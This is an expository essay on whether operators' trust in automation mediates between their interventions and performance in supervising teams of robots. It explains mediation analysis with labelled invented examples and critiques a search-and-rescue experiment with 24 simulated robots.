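# Operator trust as a mediator between automation use and system performance in the supervisory control of robots

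## Supervising robots, and the claim that trust links use to performance

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated machines, watches them and steps in when needed, instead of steering them continuously. Operators run power stations, ships, aircraft and teams of robots this way. Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, hold that operators' trust in the automation governs how often they step in, and therefore affects how well they and the machines perform together.

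Suppose that six small robots are searching a damaged building for victims. An automatic planner chooses each robot's next destination, and a map fills in on the operator's screen as the robots move from room to room. Robot 4 has gone up and down the same corridor for a minute. It may be stuck, or the planner may be routing it around a blocked door that the operator cannot see. The operator can leave it alone or drive it by hand, but while she drives it, nobody is watching the other five. The main experiment behind the claim about trust used a search-and-rescue task of this sort.

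### The supervisor's job

In February 1983 nine researchers met for two days in Sarasota, Florida, to work out how to study supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the meeting. In the workshop's report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) took the name "supervisory control" from the boss of a human staff, who gives general directions, leaves the details to subordinates and gets back a summary of the results. They described the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better next time.

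An intervention is any act by which the operator overrides or redirects the automation. It can be as small as a lift operator pressing a button to reopen the doors for an approaching passenger, one of the workshop's examples. Teleoperation, which means driving a robot by hand from a distance, is much more demanding. Driving robot 4 from the control room takes up the operator's attention for as long as it lasts.

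An operator who doubts the planner can drive a single robot herself all day, but with six she has to leave most of them to the planner most of the time, whatever she thinks of it. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) addresses how many robots one person can supervise. When it was written, most robots in operation still needed several people each, and researchers wanted one person to control several robots. Among the quantities it discusses are neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its expected performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what to tell it and tell it. If a robot runs acceptably for 120 seconds and each interaction takes 30, the operator can deal with four others while the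 first one runs, so she can handle five in all. The real number is lower, because two robots may need help at the same moment, and because the operator takes time to notice that a robot is in trouble and to choose which one to see to first.

These demands make up the operator's workload, which is how much a task demands of a person's mental capacity. Experimenters measure it with rating scales or by the share of time the operator is occupied. An operator with a high workload may leave robot 4 alone for reasons unrelated to trust.

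System performance means the result that the operator and the robots achieve together, such as the number of victims found. Crandall and Cummings measured it in a task where participants had eight minutes to fetch objects from a simulated maze with a team of robots. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out. Each robot planned its own path to a goal the participant gave it, and the participant could redraw that path with the mouse. A good path raised the score whether the robot planned it or the participant redrew it, so an experimenter could not tell from the score alone which of them was responsible.

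Reliability is how often the automation is right. It is a property of the automation alone, and in experiments the researcher usually sets it, for instance by making the planner choose badly one time in five.

### Trust is an attitude, and dependence is a behaviour

The definition of trust that best fits this subject comes from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*. Trust is the attitude that another agent, a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions hold in the damaged building. The operator is uncertain because she cannot see everything that the planner's choices depend on, and she is vulnerable because she fails to find somebody if those choices are bad. She would have little need for trust if she could check every move without spending time or effort.

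An operator depends on automation when she leaves a task to it or acts on its advice. Lee and See call this behaviour "reliance", but researchers who study warning systems often use that word more narrowly. In their usage, an operator complies with an alarm when she acts because it has sounded, and relies on it when she does nothing because it is silent. Compliance and reliance are then two forms of dependence.

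Lee and See separate the attitude from the behaviour by drawing on the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the building, the operator believes that the planner has handled blocked doors well so far, so she trusts it, intends to leave robot 4 alone, and does. But the sequence can break at any step. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, and others for whom switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. An operator who thinks the planner is hopeless may also leave robot 4 to it because she is busy getting robot 2 out of a stairwell. Anyone who inferred trust from her logged dependence on the planner would be wrong.

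Not everyone separates trust from use. Lee and See collect definitions of trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or even a state of risk that a person has already entered. Sheridan himself later blurred the distinction. *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019) defines trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and use the automation nevertheless, counts dependence among its attributes, and allows researchers to measure it by whether a person actually uses the automation. This is harmless for many purposes, but not for testing whether trust links use to performance, because trust measured by use will predict use in every experiment. The claim is worth testing only if trust is measured separately, so that an operator can trust the planner and still override it.

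An operator who trusts the planner may still take over a robot because she has more self-confidence, meaning belief in her own ability to do the task by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee's doctoral dissertation, used four experiments to study how operators' trust in automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control related to their use of the automation. On this view, trust has to be compared with self-confidence. A moderate level of trust may be enough for an operator who doubts her own driving to leave the robots alone, but too little for one who is confident in hers.

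### Depending too much and too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make bad decisions. Disuse is relying on it too little, by neglecting it or using it less than its abilities justify.

Lee and See open their review with real cases of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. In a case of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

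Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often attribute these alarms to designers overlooking how rare the target is. Suppose that one room in a hundred holds a victim, and that a robot's sensor flags every room with a victim but also 5% of the empty ones. For each hundred rooms, the operator gets one true alarm and about five false ones. The sensor classifies about 95% of rooms correctly, yet roughly five alarms in six send her to an empty room. An operator who starts to ignore the alarms is right that most are false, but she will also miss the victim.

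Parasuraman and Riley use the term "automation abuse" for cases where designers automate functions, and managers install the result, without regard to the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can in turn lead to misuse and disuse. The concept usefully corrects accounts in which everything depends on the operator's attitude. If a manager gives one person twenty robots that each need help every minute, the operator will leave some of them alone for too long, whatever her level of trust.

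Parasuraman and Riley think trust alone cannot predict what an operator will do. They list it with workload and risk as factors that can influence use, and warn that prediction is difficult because these factors interact and people differ so much. Lee and See give trust a larger role, but they too write that it guides dependence without completely determining it. They link misuse and disuse partly to calibration, which is how well trust matches what the automation can do.

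### Where the claim comes from

Lee and See credit the central idea to Sheridan, citing a 1975 paper and the 1984 workshop report. In their summary, trust mediates relationships between people and may also mediate relationships between people and automation. "Mediates" here loosely means something like "stands between and regulates". In the stricter statistical sense, a cause produces its effect through an intermediate variable that researchers can measure.

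In their 1984 report, Sheridan and Hennessy write that it is the perception of trustworthiness "that determines operator behavior, not actual trustworthiness". An operator who doubts the system, even one that deserves more trust, may spend a lot of extra time checking its low-level functions, and past some point will prefer to do the job by hand. The operator may indeed be more efficient that way, they add, so taking over out of distrust is not always a mistake.

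Later in the report, in a discussion of how supervisory systems fail, they connect this behaviour to results. An operator may exercise control too rarely because the system has always done well, or too often because it has failed before. Too much control adds noise and can make the whole system unstable. Together, these remarks contain nearly the whole claim: past performance shapes trust, trust shapes how often the operator intervenes, and the frequency of intervention affects how well the system performs.

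The claim that trust links use to performance is weakly supported here, because it rests on the considered opinion of nine experts, who in the same passages give rival explanations for the same behaviour. An operator may hold back because she cannot cope, wants to avoid responsibility or forgets, and she may meddle because she does not understand what the system will do if left alone, or because she likes to be involved. The workshop participants also knew of a 1982 study that is hard to reconcile with any simple explanation. In it, fairly inexperienced operators sometimes handed a task to a computer algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that trust in supervisory control still needed a theory, and that its proper criteria needed to be studied.

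Muir took up that work in the 1980s. Lee and See cite her 1987 paper as one source for the idea of calibration, and her 1989 research as an early laboratory demonstration that trust between a person and a machine can be meaningfully measured. She and Neville Moray, who had been one of the nine at Sarasota, broke trust in a machine down into reliability, dependability, competence, predictability, faith and responsibility. Some of these terms, such as faith, sound more like descriptions of a person than of a machine, as one would expect from a theory that applies trust between people to machines. Sheridan had his own set of seven attributes, first proposed for military command systems, and in 2019 he judged that the two sets mostly agreed. He sorts his own more strictly. Five of them, including statistical reliability and robustness, are properties of the automation that make it trustworthy,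 and only familiarity and dependence belong to the user. An engineer can improve the first five without much changing the operator's trust.

The claim is that operators' trust in the automation affects how often they intervene, which in turn affects how well they and the robots perform together. Either link could be false. Operators who distrust the planner might not take over more often if their workload or self-confidence determines when they intervene. Taking over might help in some buildings and do harm in others, so more trust would sometimes mean fewer victims found. Even if trust, intervention and performance are correlated, trust may not be the cause. The planner's reliability could affect all three, or good performance could make operators more trusting.

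## What it means to call trust a mediator

Lee and See use "mediates" in a loose sense, meaning that something plays some part in how one thing leads to another. Such a claim is hard to refute, because it would be true even if trust only occasionally influenced a few operators.

In the stricter, statistical sense, the claim that trust is a mediator is worth testing because it could be false. To test it, a researcher has to name a cause, a mediator and an outcome, show that the cause changes the mediator and that the mediator changes the outcome, and estimate how much of the cause's effect on the outcome occurs through the mediator.

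### Two regressions and a product

Suppose 60 operators each supervise a team of search robots. The experimenter randomly gives half of them a planner whose advice is right 70% of the time, and the other half one that is right 90% of the time. Partway through, each operator rates her trust in the planner from 1 to 7, and the experimenter then records the share of its later suggestions that she accepts. Call the planner's reliability X (0 for the worse planner, 1 for the better), trust M and acceptance Y. The figures in this example are invented.

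Judd, Yzerbyt and Muller, in *Mediation and Moderation*, a textbook chapter, split the effect of X with two regressions, which are equations that predict one quantity from others:

M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

The i terms are starting values, and the e terms are what the equations don't explain about each operator. Path a is the effect of reliability on trust. Path b is the difference in acceptance that goes with one more point of trust among operators with the same planner. Path c′ is the direct effect of reliability on acceptance when trust stays the same.

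In a hypothetical experiment, operators with the worse planner rate their trust in it at 3.5 on average and accept 50% of its suggestions, while operators with the better planner rate their trust at 4.7 and accept 70%. The difference in trust, a, is 1.2, and the total effect of reliability on acceptance is 0.20. If b is 0.10 in the second regression, the indirect effect, ab, is 1.2 × 0.10 = 0.12, and the direct effect is the remaining 0.08. Trust therefore accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points by which acceptance is higher with the better planner.

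Kenny, a psychologist who helped to establish mediation analysis in the 1980s, prefers to report the indirect effect itself rather than its share of the total effect, as in "trust explains 60% of the effect". He warns on his web page about mediation that this ratio is very unstable when the total effect is small, and that it can even be negative or greater than one.

The other 8 points may arise because an operator can see on the map that a suggestion is sensible and accepts it without trusting the planner any more than before. Judd and colleagues point out that an effect is "direct" only relative to the mediators in the model, so an unmeasured variable may carry it. For example, if the better planner also reduces the operator's workload, and a less busy operator accepts more advice, c′ includes that effect.

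*A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) defines the indirect effect without using a regression. For an operator with the better planner, it is how much her acceptance would change if her trust moved from the level the worse planner would have given her to the level the better one gives her, while the planner stayed the same. In the example, average acceptance would rise from 0.58 to 0.70, the same 0.12 as before. But nobody can observe the 0.58, because no operator can use the better planner with the trust she would have had in the worse one. Every estimate of mediation therefore depends on assumptions about that unobserved value.

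The researcher also needs to know how much the 0.12 could vary by chance. An older test assumed that estimates of the product ab follow a bell curve, but the distribution of a product of two uncertain numbers tends to be lopsided. Kenny recommends the percentile bootstrap instead. The computer draws 60 operators at random from the original 60, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It runs both regressions on the new sample and multiplies a by b. After 5,000 rounds, it sorts the products and drops the lowest 125 and the highest 125. If the rest run from 0.05 to 0.21, that range is the 95% interval, and the researcher concludes that there is an indirect effect because the interval excludes zero.

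Such intervals can be wide. In an illustrative data set of 40 people that Judd and colleagues analyze, the indirect effect is a drop of about 15 points on the outcome measure, with a bootstrap interval from roughly 6 to 28 points.

Older practice also required a significant total effect before anyone looked for a mediator. Newsom (2025) teaches that this step-by-step approach tends to miss real mediation. Imai and colleagues explain that this can happen when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and cancel out. For example, a better planner might find more victims by itself, but operators might also trust it more, watch the robots less closely and miss some victims. The total effect could then be near zero even though both the direct and indirect effects exist.

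### Three different chains

The example treats reliability as the cause and acceptance of advice, a form of dependence, as the outcome. It does not include a count of victims. Someone who says that trust is a mediator may mean this chain or either of two others, and evidence for one chain is not evidence for the others.

The chain from reliability to trust to dependence is the easiest to test, because the experimenter can set the reliability. It is also the closest to Lee and See's account, but it ends at operators' behavior and doesn't include system performance. Evidence that reliability affects dependence through trust would still not show whether operators who accepted more advice found more victims.

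In the Sarasota workshop report, the chain instead runs from trust to intervention to performance, so trust is the cause and intervention is the mediator. More trust should mean fewer interventions, so path a is negative. If interventions harm the search, path b is also negative, and the product of the two is positive, which means that trust improves performance. If interventions rescue robots that the planner has sent into dead ends, b is positive and trust lowers performance.

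The phrase "trust mediates between automation use and system performance" describes a third order, in which use affects trust and trust affects performance. This requires that experience of using the automation changes trust, which is plausible. An operator who leaves robot 4 in its corridor and sees it find a way round the blocked door learns something about the planner that an operator who always takes over does not. The link from trust to performance is less direct, because trust can affect the score only through what the operator does next. The full chain is therefore use, then trust, then later use, then performance. Early use also affects performance directly, since a good planner finds victims whether or not the operator trusts it.

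To test this chain, a researcher would have to measure use early in the session, then trust, then performance. Total use for the whole session would not work because it also includes later use, which trust itself affects.

### Why trust cannot be measured by dependence

A mediation analysis cannot test the role of trust if trust is inferred from how often the computer log shows operators accepting the planner's advice. Accepting advice is a form of automation use, so the regressions would include the same behavior as both predictor and mediator. Sheridan's 2019 definition would allow this measure in place of a rating scale, on the reasoning that operators who accept more advice must trust the planner more.

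If the researcher in the invented experiment uses acceptance as her measure of trust, path a becomes the effect of reliability on acceptance, which is 0.20. The second regression then predicts acceptance from reliability and acceptance itself, so it fits perfectly, with b equal to 1 and c′ equal to 0. The indirect effect is 0.20 × 1 = 0.20, which equals the total effect. She would conclude that trust fully mediates the effect of reliability, even if the operators felt nothing about the planner.

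The other two chains fail for different reasons. If trust is defined as the absence of intervention, it necessarily predicts intervention perfectly, and analyzing the whole chain reduces to analyzing the relation between intervention and performance under a new label. If trust is defined as use, the cause and the mediator in the chain from use to performance are the same variable, so regression cannot separate their effects.

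Rating scales can have a milder form of the same fault. An item such as "I would let the planner decide" is itself about dependence, so its correlation with dependence comes partly from its wording. Judd and colleagues raise a related worry about studies that measure both the mediator and the outcome by questionnaire: some people tend to give high ratings, which by itself makes the two measures correlate.

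### What has to be true for the numbers to mean anything

The product ab estimates a causal effect only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. The most troublesome is that no common cause affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose that trust has no effect on acceptance, and that the better planner raises acceptance by 20 percentage points entirely by the direct route. Suppose also that half of the operators in each group are easy-going, which raises their trust rating by one point and their acceptance of advice by 10 percentage points. If nothing else varies, the regressions return a = 1.2, b = 0.10 and c′ = 0.08. These are the figures of the original example, with an indirect effect of 0.12, but here the true indirect effect is zero.

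The random draw makes the two groups of operators alike on average, so the estimates of path a and the total effect are sound. Path b, though, comes from comparing operators within a group, and the draw did not decide which of them would trust the planner at 3 and which at 6. Imai and colleagues therefore require sequential ignorability, which has two conditions. The assignment of the cause must be as good as random, and so must the level of the mediator among people with the same cause and the same measured characteristics. The draw guarantees only the first condition. Holding trust constant may even create a difference between the groups, because an operator who gives the worse planner 5 out of 7 may have missed its mistakes, while one who gives the better planner a 5 may only have watched it work.

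Imai and colleagues' running example has the same structure as a trust experiment. In a field trial, 1,801 unemployed people received either job-search workshops or a booklet of tips, and the supposed mediator was confidence in their ability to look for a job. The workshops appeared to reduce depression through confidence by 0.016 on a five-point scale, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.03. Imai and colleagues then used a sensitivity analysis to find how strong an unmeasured common cause of confidence and depression would have to be to reduce this effect to zero. For the effect among people in the workshops, a correlation of about 0.17 between the unexplained parts of the two regressions would be enough. In another study they cite, it would have taken 0.48. They regard a mediation analysis as incomplete without this step.

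A mediator must also come after the cause and before the outcome. Trust measured by a questionnaire at the end of a session is therefore a poor mediator for what the operator did during it, because her answers may reflect how the session went. Giving the questionnaire earlier helps but does not prove that trust affected performance, because an operator who did well in the practice run may start out more trusting and also do well in the main task.

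Mediation also assumes that the outcome does not affect the mediator. This is hard to defend in supervisory control, because operators watch the robots succeed or fail and adjust their trust as they work. Researchers have built simulation models based on this feedback loop. Some researchers try to check the causal direction by swapping the mediator and the outcome and comparing the fit of the two models, but Kenny considers this practice flawed.

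The basic regressions also assume that a point of trust has the same effect whichever planner the operator has. This may be roughly true when the outcome is acceptance, but it is hard to believe when the outcome is the number of victims found, since trusting a bad planner should affect the search differently from trusting a good one. Imai and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the indirect effect differ between the conditions, as a(b + dX), where d is the difference in b between the two planners. Suppose that each additional point of trust leads the operator to find half a victim fewer with the worse planner (b = −0.5) and half a victim more with the better one (so d = 1). With a at 1.2, the indirect effect is −0.6 victims under the worse planner and +0.6 under the better. A regression without d would estimate an indirect effect close to zero, and the researcher would conclude that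 trust made no difference.

Errors in measuring the mediator usually bias the estimated indirect effect in the opposite direction from easy-going operators. If trust ratings are noisy, the regressions understate b, so part of trust's effect is counted in the direct effect. Judd and colleagues do not think the two biases cancel out. They suspect that most published analyses substantially overestimate the indirect effect, because the mediator and the outcome share causes that nobody measured.

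Researchers have known about these problems for decades and mostly ignored them. Kenny describes a review of 50 mediation studies published in 2002, of which seven mentioned common causes and one mentioned measurement error in the mediator. His 1986 paper with Baron, the most prominent account of the method, did not list common causes among its assumptions. Its first draft had a section on them, which the editor suggested cutting.

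### Manipulating the mediator, and comparing operators with themselves

One response is to vary the mediator experimentally. Judd and colleagues describe a design that splits the chain into two experiments, and illustrate it with a 1974 study of job interviews by Word, Zanna and Cooper. In the first experiment, white interviewers behaved more distantly towards black applicants than towards white ones. In the second, trained interviewers treated white applicants either distantly or more warmly, and those treated distantly did worse. For trust, the first experiment would vary the planner's reliability and measure trust. The second would vary trust, perhaps by telling operators different things about the planner, and measure acceptance.

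The weakness is that the two experiments may not involve the same kind of trust. Trust that comes from reading a favourable description may not behave like trust that comes from watching the planner do well for half an hour. Even if it did, the two results might not combine. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) state in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* that randomising both the cause and the intermediate variable is still not enough to identify a mechanism. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the better planner raises trust by 2.4 points in half the operators, but their trust has no effect on what they accept. In the other half, acceptance rises by 0.20 for each point of trust, but the better planner doesn't change their trust. The first experiment finds an average a of 1.2 and the second an average b of 0.10. Their product is 0.12, even though the better planner changed no operator's acceptance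 through trust.

Another response is to have each operator use both planners, so that she serves as her own comparison. Judd, Kenny and McClelland (2001), in *Estimating and Testing Mediation and Moderation in Within-Subject Designs*, proposed the dominant method for this case. For each operator, the analyst subtracts trust in the worse planner from trust in the better one, and does the same for acceptance. The average trust difference is path a. The analyst then regresses the acceptance differences on the trust differences and on each operator's average trust across the two planners, measured from the group average. The slope on the trust difference is path b, and the intercept is the direct effect, which is the expected change in acceptance for an operator of average trust whose trust did not change. With the same invented figures, trust rises by 1.2 on average, the slope is 0.10 and the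 intercept is 0.08.

The original method tested these parts separately. *Two-Condition Within-Participant Statistical Mediation Analysis* recast it as a product of paths, ab, so researchers can compute a bootstrap confidence interval for ab here too.

The subtraction removes the effect of the easy-going operators in the earlier example. If an operator rates every planner a point higher and accepts 10 points more advice from each, neither habit affects her differences. The subtraction does not remove a common cause that changes along with the planner. An operator who was tired when she used the worse planner may have trusted it less and overridden it less because of her fatigue, not because of the planner.

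*Selecting a Within- or Between-Subject Design for Mediation* reports simulations in which within-subject designs needed about half as many participants as between-subject designs to detect an indirect effect of the same size. However, within-subject designs assume that nothing carries over from one condition to the next. This is doubtful for trust, which is thought to grow out of experience. An operator who has spent twenty minutes rescuing robots from a bad planner will probably start out trusting the next one less. Varying the order of the planners spreads this carryover across both conditions but does not remove it, and distrust learned from the bad planner may last longer than trust learned from the good one.

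### How weak links multiply

Even if all the assumptions hold, the indirect effect can be surprisingly small because it is the product of the effects along the chain. For example, suppose trust affects performance only through dependence, which is called full mediation. If trust and dependence correlate at 0.15, and dependence and performance at 0.5, then trust and performance correlate at 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Trust therefore accounts for 0.075² ≈ 0.0056 of the variance in performance, a little over half of one per cent.

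If the standard deviation of operators' scores is four victims, an operator whose trust is one standard deviation above average should find 0.3 more victims. An experimenter would need about 1,400 operators for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.075 at the 5% level. Better questionnaires would raise the correlation only slightly. If a fifth of the variance in the trust ratings were noise, removing it would raise the 0.15 to about 0.17 and the product to about 0.08.

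These figures describe ordinary differences between operators who face the same planner. An experimenter who shifted everyone's trust by three standard deviations could expect a larger change in performance, of nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. But each further link shrinks the product. In the chain from early use to trust to later use to performance, even a fairly strong correlation of 0.4 between early use and trust would leave only 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.03.

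## The search-and-rescue experiment behind the claim

Much of the case that trust affects performance through intervention comes from one experiment with simulated rescue robots. In *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (2012), Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli presented it as a study of how two people should divide a team of robots between them. They did not measure trust. In *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (2013), Gao, Clare and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and concluded that trust had been crucial.

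### Two operators and 24 robots

Forty-eight people, most of them students, worked in pairs. After 15 minutes of training, each pair did three 25-minute sessions in a simulated building that held 34 victims. The layout stayed the same, but the victims were in different places each time. An automatic planner guided 24 robots through the building, and their camera images appeared as thumbnails on the operators' screens. An operator who spotted a victim selected the robot, drove it by hand if necessary to bring the victim back into view, and marked the victim's position on a map. A mark counted if it was within a metre of the victim.

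The operator could also take over a robot at any other time, for instance to send it to a room that the planner was neglecting. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that repeats the 2013 analysis, Clare (2013) points out that teleoperation was the only way to intervene. Operators used it both to mark victims and to guide the search.

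Half of the pairs split the robots, 12 each, and the other half shared all 24. Each pair did three sessions: one without alerts, one in which an alert suggested moving on whenever an operator had spent more than 30 seconds on a robot, and one in which the system also switched the operator to another robot five seconds after the alert. The order of the sessions varied between pairs. Neither the split nor the alerts made a significant difference to the number of victims found. Excluding each pair's first session, pairs in the better conditions found about 23 of the 34 victims.

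*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) describes the planner more fully. The planner kept a grid map of what the robots had seen, identified places where a robot was likely to find new information, and searched for the route that would gather the most. Each robot sent its planned route to some nearby robots so that they could avoid collisions and search elsewhere. The planner gave no credit for visiting a place twice, but it let a route double back. A robot could therefore cross searched ground on its way to somewhere new, and an operator watching the map might think it was going round in circles.

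### From driving to distrust

Operators spent more time driving robots by hand in later sessions than in earlier ones (F(2,141) = 7.37, p < 0.001), and session order accounted for about 9% of the variation in driving time. In interviews after the experiment, many participants said the planner was not very good and could not be trusted. Robots went back to places they had already explored, sometimes several times, and left others unexplored.

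In the 2013 paper, the researchers then sorted the 144 operator-sessions (48 people, three sessions each) by how often the operator used teleoperation. For each session, they counted teleoperation "actions" per minute and smoothed the counts into 21 overlapping five-minute averages. They grouped the resulting curves using hierarchical clustering, which sorts cases into nested groups by similarity. This produced six groups. The researchers dropped three that held only seven sessions in total, leaving a low, a medium and a high group.

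Operators in the low group found significantly fewer victims than those in the other two (F(2,134) = 16.67, p < 0.001). The paper gives the group averages only in a chart, but the F value implies that group membership accounts for about a fifth of the variation in victims found. The high group did not find significantly more victims than the medium group, but it reported more time pressure (F(2,134) = 68.37, p < 0.001 across the three groups). The groups did not differ on the other five items of the workload questionnaire or on overall workload, although the abstract says that the most active operators reported "higher workload".

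From these findings Gao and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Operators drove robots by hand for longer in later sessions.
2. Many of them said afterwards that the planner could not be trusted.
3. So operators lost trust as the sessions went on, and intervened more because of it.
4. Operators found the fewest victims in the sessions with the least frequent teleoperation.
5. So there is an "indirect, but crucial" relationship between trust and system performance.

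The researchers based the chain from trust to intervention to performance on two separate comparisons, one between sessions over time and one between groups of sessions. They did not estimate an indirect effect, which would have required a trust score for each operator.

Intervention links trust to performance only loosely, because it is measured in minutes of driving when compared with trust and in number of actions when compared with performance. These measures did not move together in this experiment. When the system enforced a switch, operators took over a robot about 50 times per session, for 22 seconds at a time. When it only suggested one, they took over about 42 times, for 29 seconds at a time. Without alerts, they took over even less often and for longer each time, and their total driving time was, if anything, the highest of the three conditions.

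An "action" is not the same as a takeover, and was probably a single steering command. Clare gives his simulation's errors as both counts and percentages, which together imply averages of very roughly 100, 300 and 650 actions for the low, medium and high groups. A session had only 40 or 50 takeovers.

### Did the operators lose trust?

Participants filled in a workload questionnaire after every session but never rated their trust in the planner. One more question on it would have shown whether trust fell, and whether it fell most among the people who went on to drive more. The interviews took place only at the end, and the 2013 paper doesn't report how many participants criticised the planner or whether the critics drove most.

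Still, the interviews provide evidence. Operators said they took over because the planner sent robots to the wrong places. But an operator may take over a robot simply because she sees it heading back into a searched room, which would be a direct effect of the planner's behaviour and would not involve trust.

Practice could also have produced the rise in driving time. The number of victims found also changed with session order. In the 2012 paper, the researchers attributed that change to learning and left the first session out of one analysis. By the start of the third session, an operator had spent 50 minutes in the same building. She knew the controls better and knew where the unexplored corners were likely to be, so driving a robot there was more worthwhile. Fatigue is also possible, since a tired operator may stay with one robot instead of scanning a wall of thumbnails. The alerts cannot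 explain the rise, because their order varied between pairs.

An experiment with two planners, one good and one bad, could separate these explanations. Practice should increase driving under both planners, whereas loss of trust should increase it mainly under the bad one. Every operator in this experiment used the same planner, so the data fit either explanation. They also fit a mixture of the two, because operators learn what the planner misses as they learn the building.

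Driving time also varied with how each pair divided the robots, which has little to do with trust. Operators who each controlled 12 robots drove for an average of 1,167 seconds per session, compared with 1,055 seconds for those who shared all 24 (p = 0.001), although both groups used the same planner. Gao and colleagues suggest that pairs who split the robots had more time to drive because they needed to talk less. Those pairs talked for about 53 seconds per session, compared with about 178 seconds for pairs who shared the robots.

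### Did more driving find more victims?

Finding a victim was itself a reason to drive, which weakens the low group's poor results as evidence that intervention helped. An operator who spots 14 victims has six more occasions to steer a robot into position than one who spots eight, even if neither drives at any other time. Some of the gap between the groups must therefore exist because finding more victims led to more teleoperation, whereas the argument needs teleoperation to have led to more victims being found. The size of that share is unknown because the 2013 analysis does not separate driving to mark victims from driving to search for them.

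Skill could also explain the link between intervening more and finding more, since someone with sharp eyes and quick hands will probably do both, whatever she thinks of the planner. The researchers had one rough indicator of skill, weekly hours of video games. It did not correlate significantly with performance, but that does little to rule out skill in general. Session order could affect both variables too. If operators acted less in their first session, while they were still learning, the low-action group may contain a large share of first sessions, and its poor scores may partly reflect inexperience. The paper doesn't break the groups down by session, by alert condition or by whether the pair shared its robots.

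The researchers formed the groups by clustering the driving data rather than assigning operators to drive a little or a lot, so the groups would be expected to differ in driving. They also chose the number of groups and dropped seven sessions. Different choices might have moved the point at which extra driving stops helping.

The significance test also wrongly treats the 137 remaining sessions as independent, although they came from 48 people who worked in 24 pairs. If each operator had behaved and scored the same way in all three sessions, there would be only about 48 independent observations, and the same gap between groups would give an F of about 5.5 and a p of about 0.007, which is still significant. If the two partners in each pair had been just as alike, p would rise to about 0.10. The real dependence is probably weaker than in either case, so the difference between groups is likely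 to be real, but the reported p < 0.001 overstates the evidence for it. This problem matters less for the finding that driving time rose across sessions, because each operator did all three, and a test that ignores this usually makes such a rise harder to detect.

The alerts are the closest thing in the data to an experiment on whether taking over more often improves performance, because the researchers controlled them. The alerts substantially increased the number of takeovers without changing the number of victims found. If taking over more often helped in itself, pairs should have found more victims in the sessions with alerts. But being interrupted by a beep after 30 seconds differs from deciding to step in, and some of the extra takeovers were probably operators going back to the robot that the system had just taken away from them.

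Across individual operators, driving time correlated only weakly with victims found (r = 0.189, p = 0.023), accounting for less than 4% of the variation. The results for whole pairs bear more directly on system performance, and the researchers found no correlation between partners' combined driving time and the total number of victims they found. One reason may be that both partners searched for the same 34 victims. In pairs that shared the robots, one partner could not find a victim the other had already marked, so an active operator could raise her own count without raising the pair's.

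Driving may still have helped pairs find victims. Pairs who drove more explored more of the building (r = 0.431), and pairs who explored more found more victims (r = 0.470). If driving helped only by covering more ground, the expected correlation between driving and victims found would be about 0.2. With 72 pair-sessions, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

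The similar scores of the medium and high groups are also hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues think that the most active operators were overloaded, because those operators reported more time pressure, and they build this idea into a simulation model in the 2013 paper. But there were only 34 victims, and the 2012 paper notes that each one found makes the next harder to find. Operators would therefore find fewer victims through extra driving late in a session, even if they had attention to spare. Feeling rushed could also have led operators to make more steering commands.

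### How poor was the planner?

In this experiment, less use of the automation went with better results. If the researchers are right that frequent drivers had less trust, then lower trust also went with more victims found, at least up to the medium group. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that trust improves performance. Operators had good reason to doubt this planner, and the researchers' interpretation is that those who did worst trusted it too much.

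The planner was poor only compared with a planner that a person corrects. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) used a very similar task in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, again with two operators and 24 robots. They compared automatic path planning with having the operators set the robots' waypoints by hand (the points on the map a robot should drive to). Automatic planning gave better performance, though they suspected that it weakened the operators' situation awareness.

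Gao's participants also depended on the planner far more than the distinction between high and low teleoperation suggests. Based on the driving times in the 2012 paper, the average operator manually controlled a robot for 70 to 78% of a 25-minute session. But each partner could drive only one robot at a time, so the planner was always running at least 22 of the 24 robots. The abstract of the 2013 paper describes the worst performers as operators who "rarely used manual control". Given those averages, they probably steered less actively rather than only watching.

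### The same sessions without trust

Gao and colleagues (2014) use the same experiment to study how partners help each other. In pairs that shared the robots, the partners' individual victim counts differed more, and the more heavily loaded partner reported less workload, than in pairs that split them. The researchers take this as a sign of "backup", in which a quicker partner picks up work that a slower one cannot get to. If so, an operator in a shared pair might use teleoperation rarely because her partner was already driving the robots that needed it. In the 2013 analysis, she would fall in the low group and her behaviour would count as a sign of trust in the planner.

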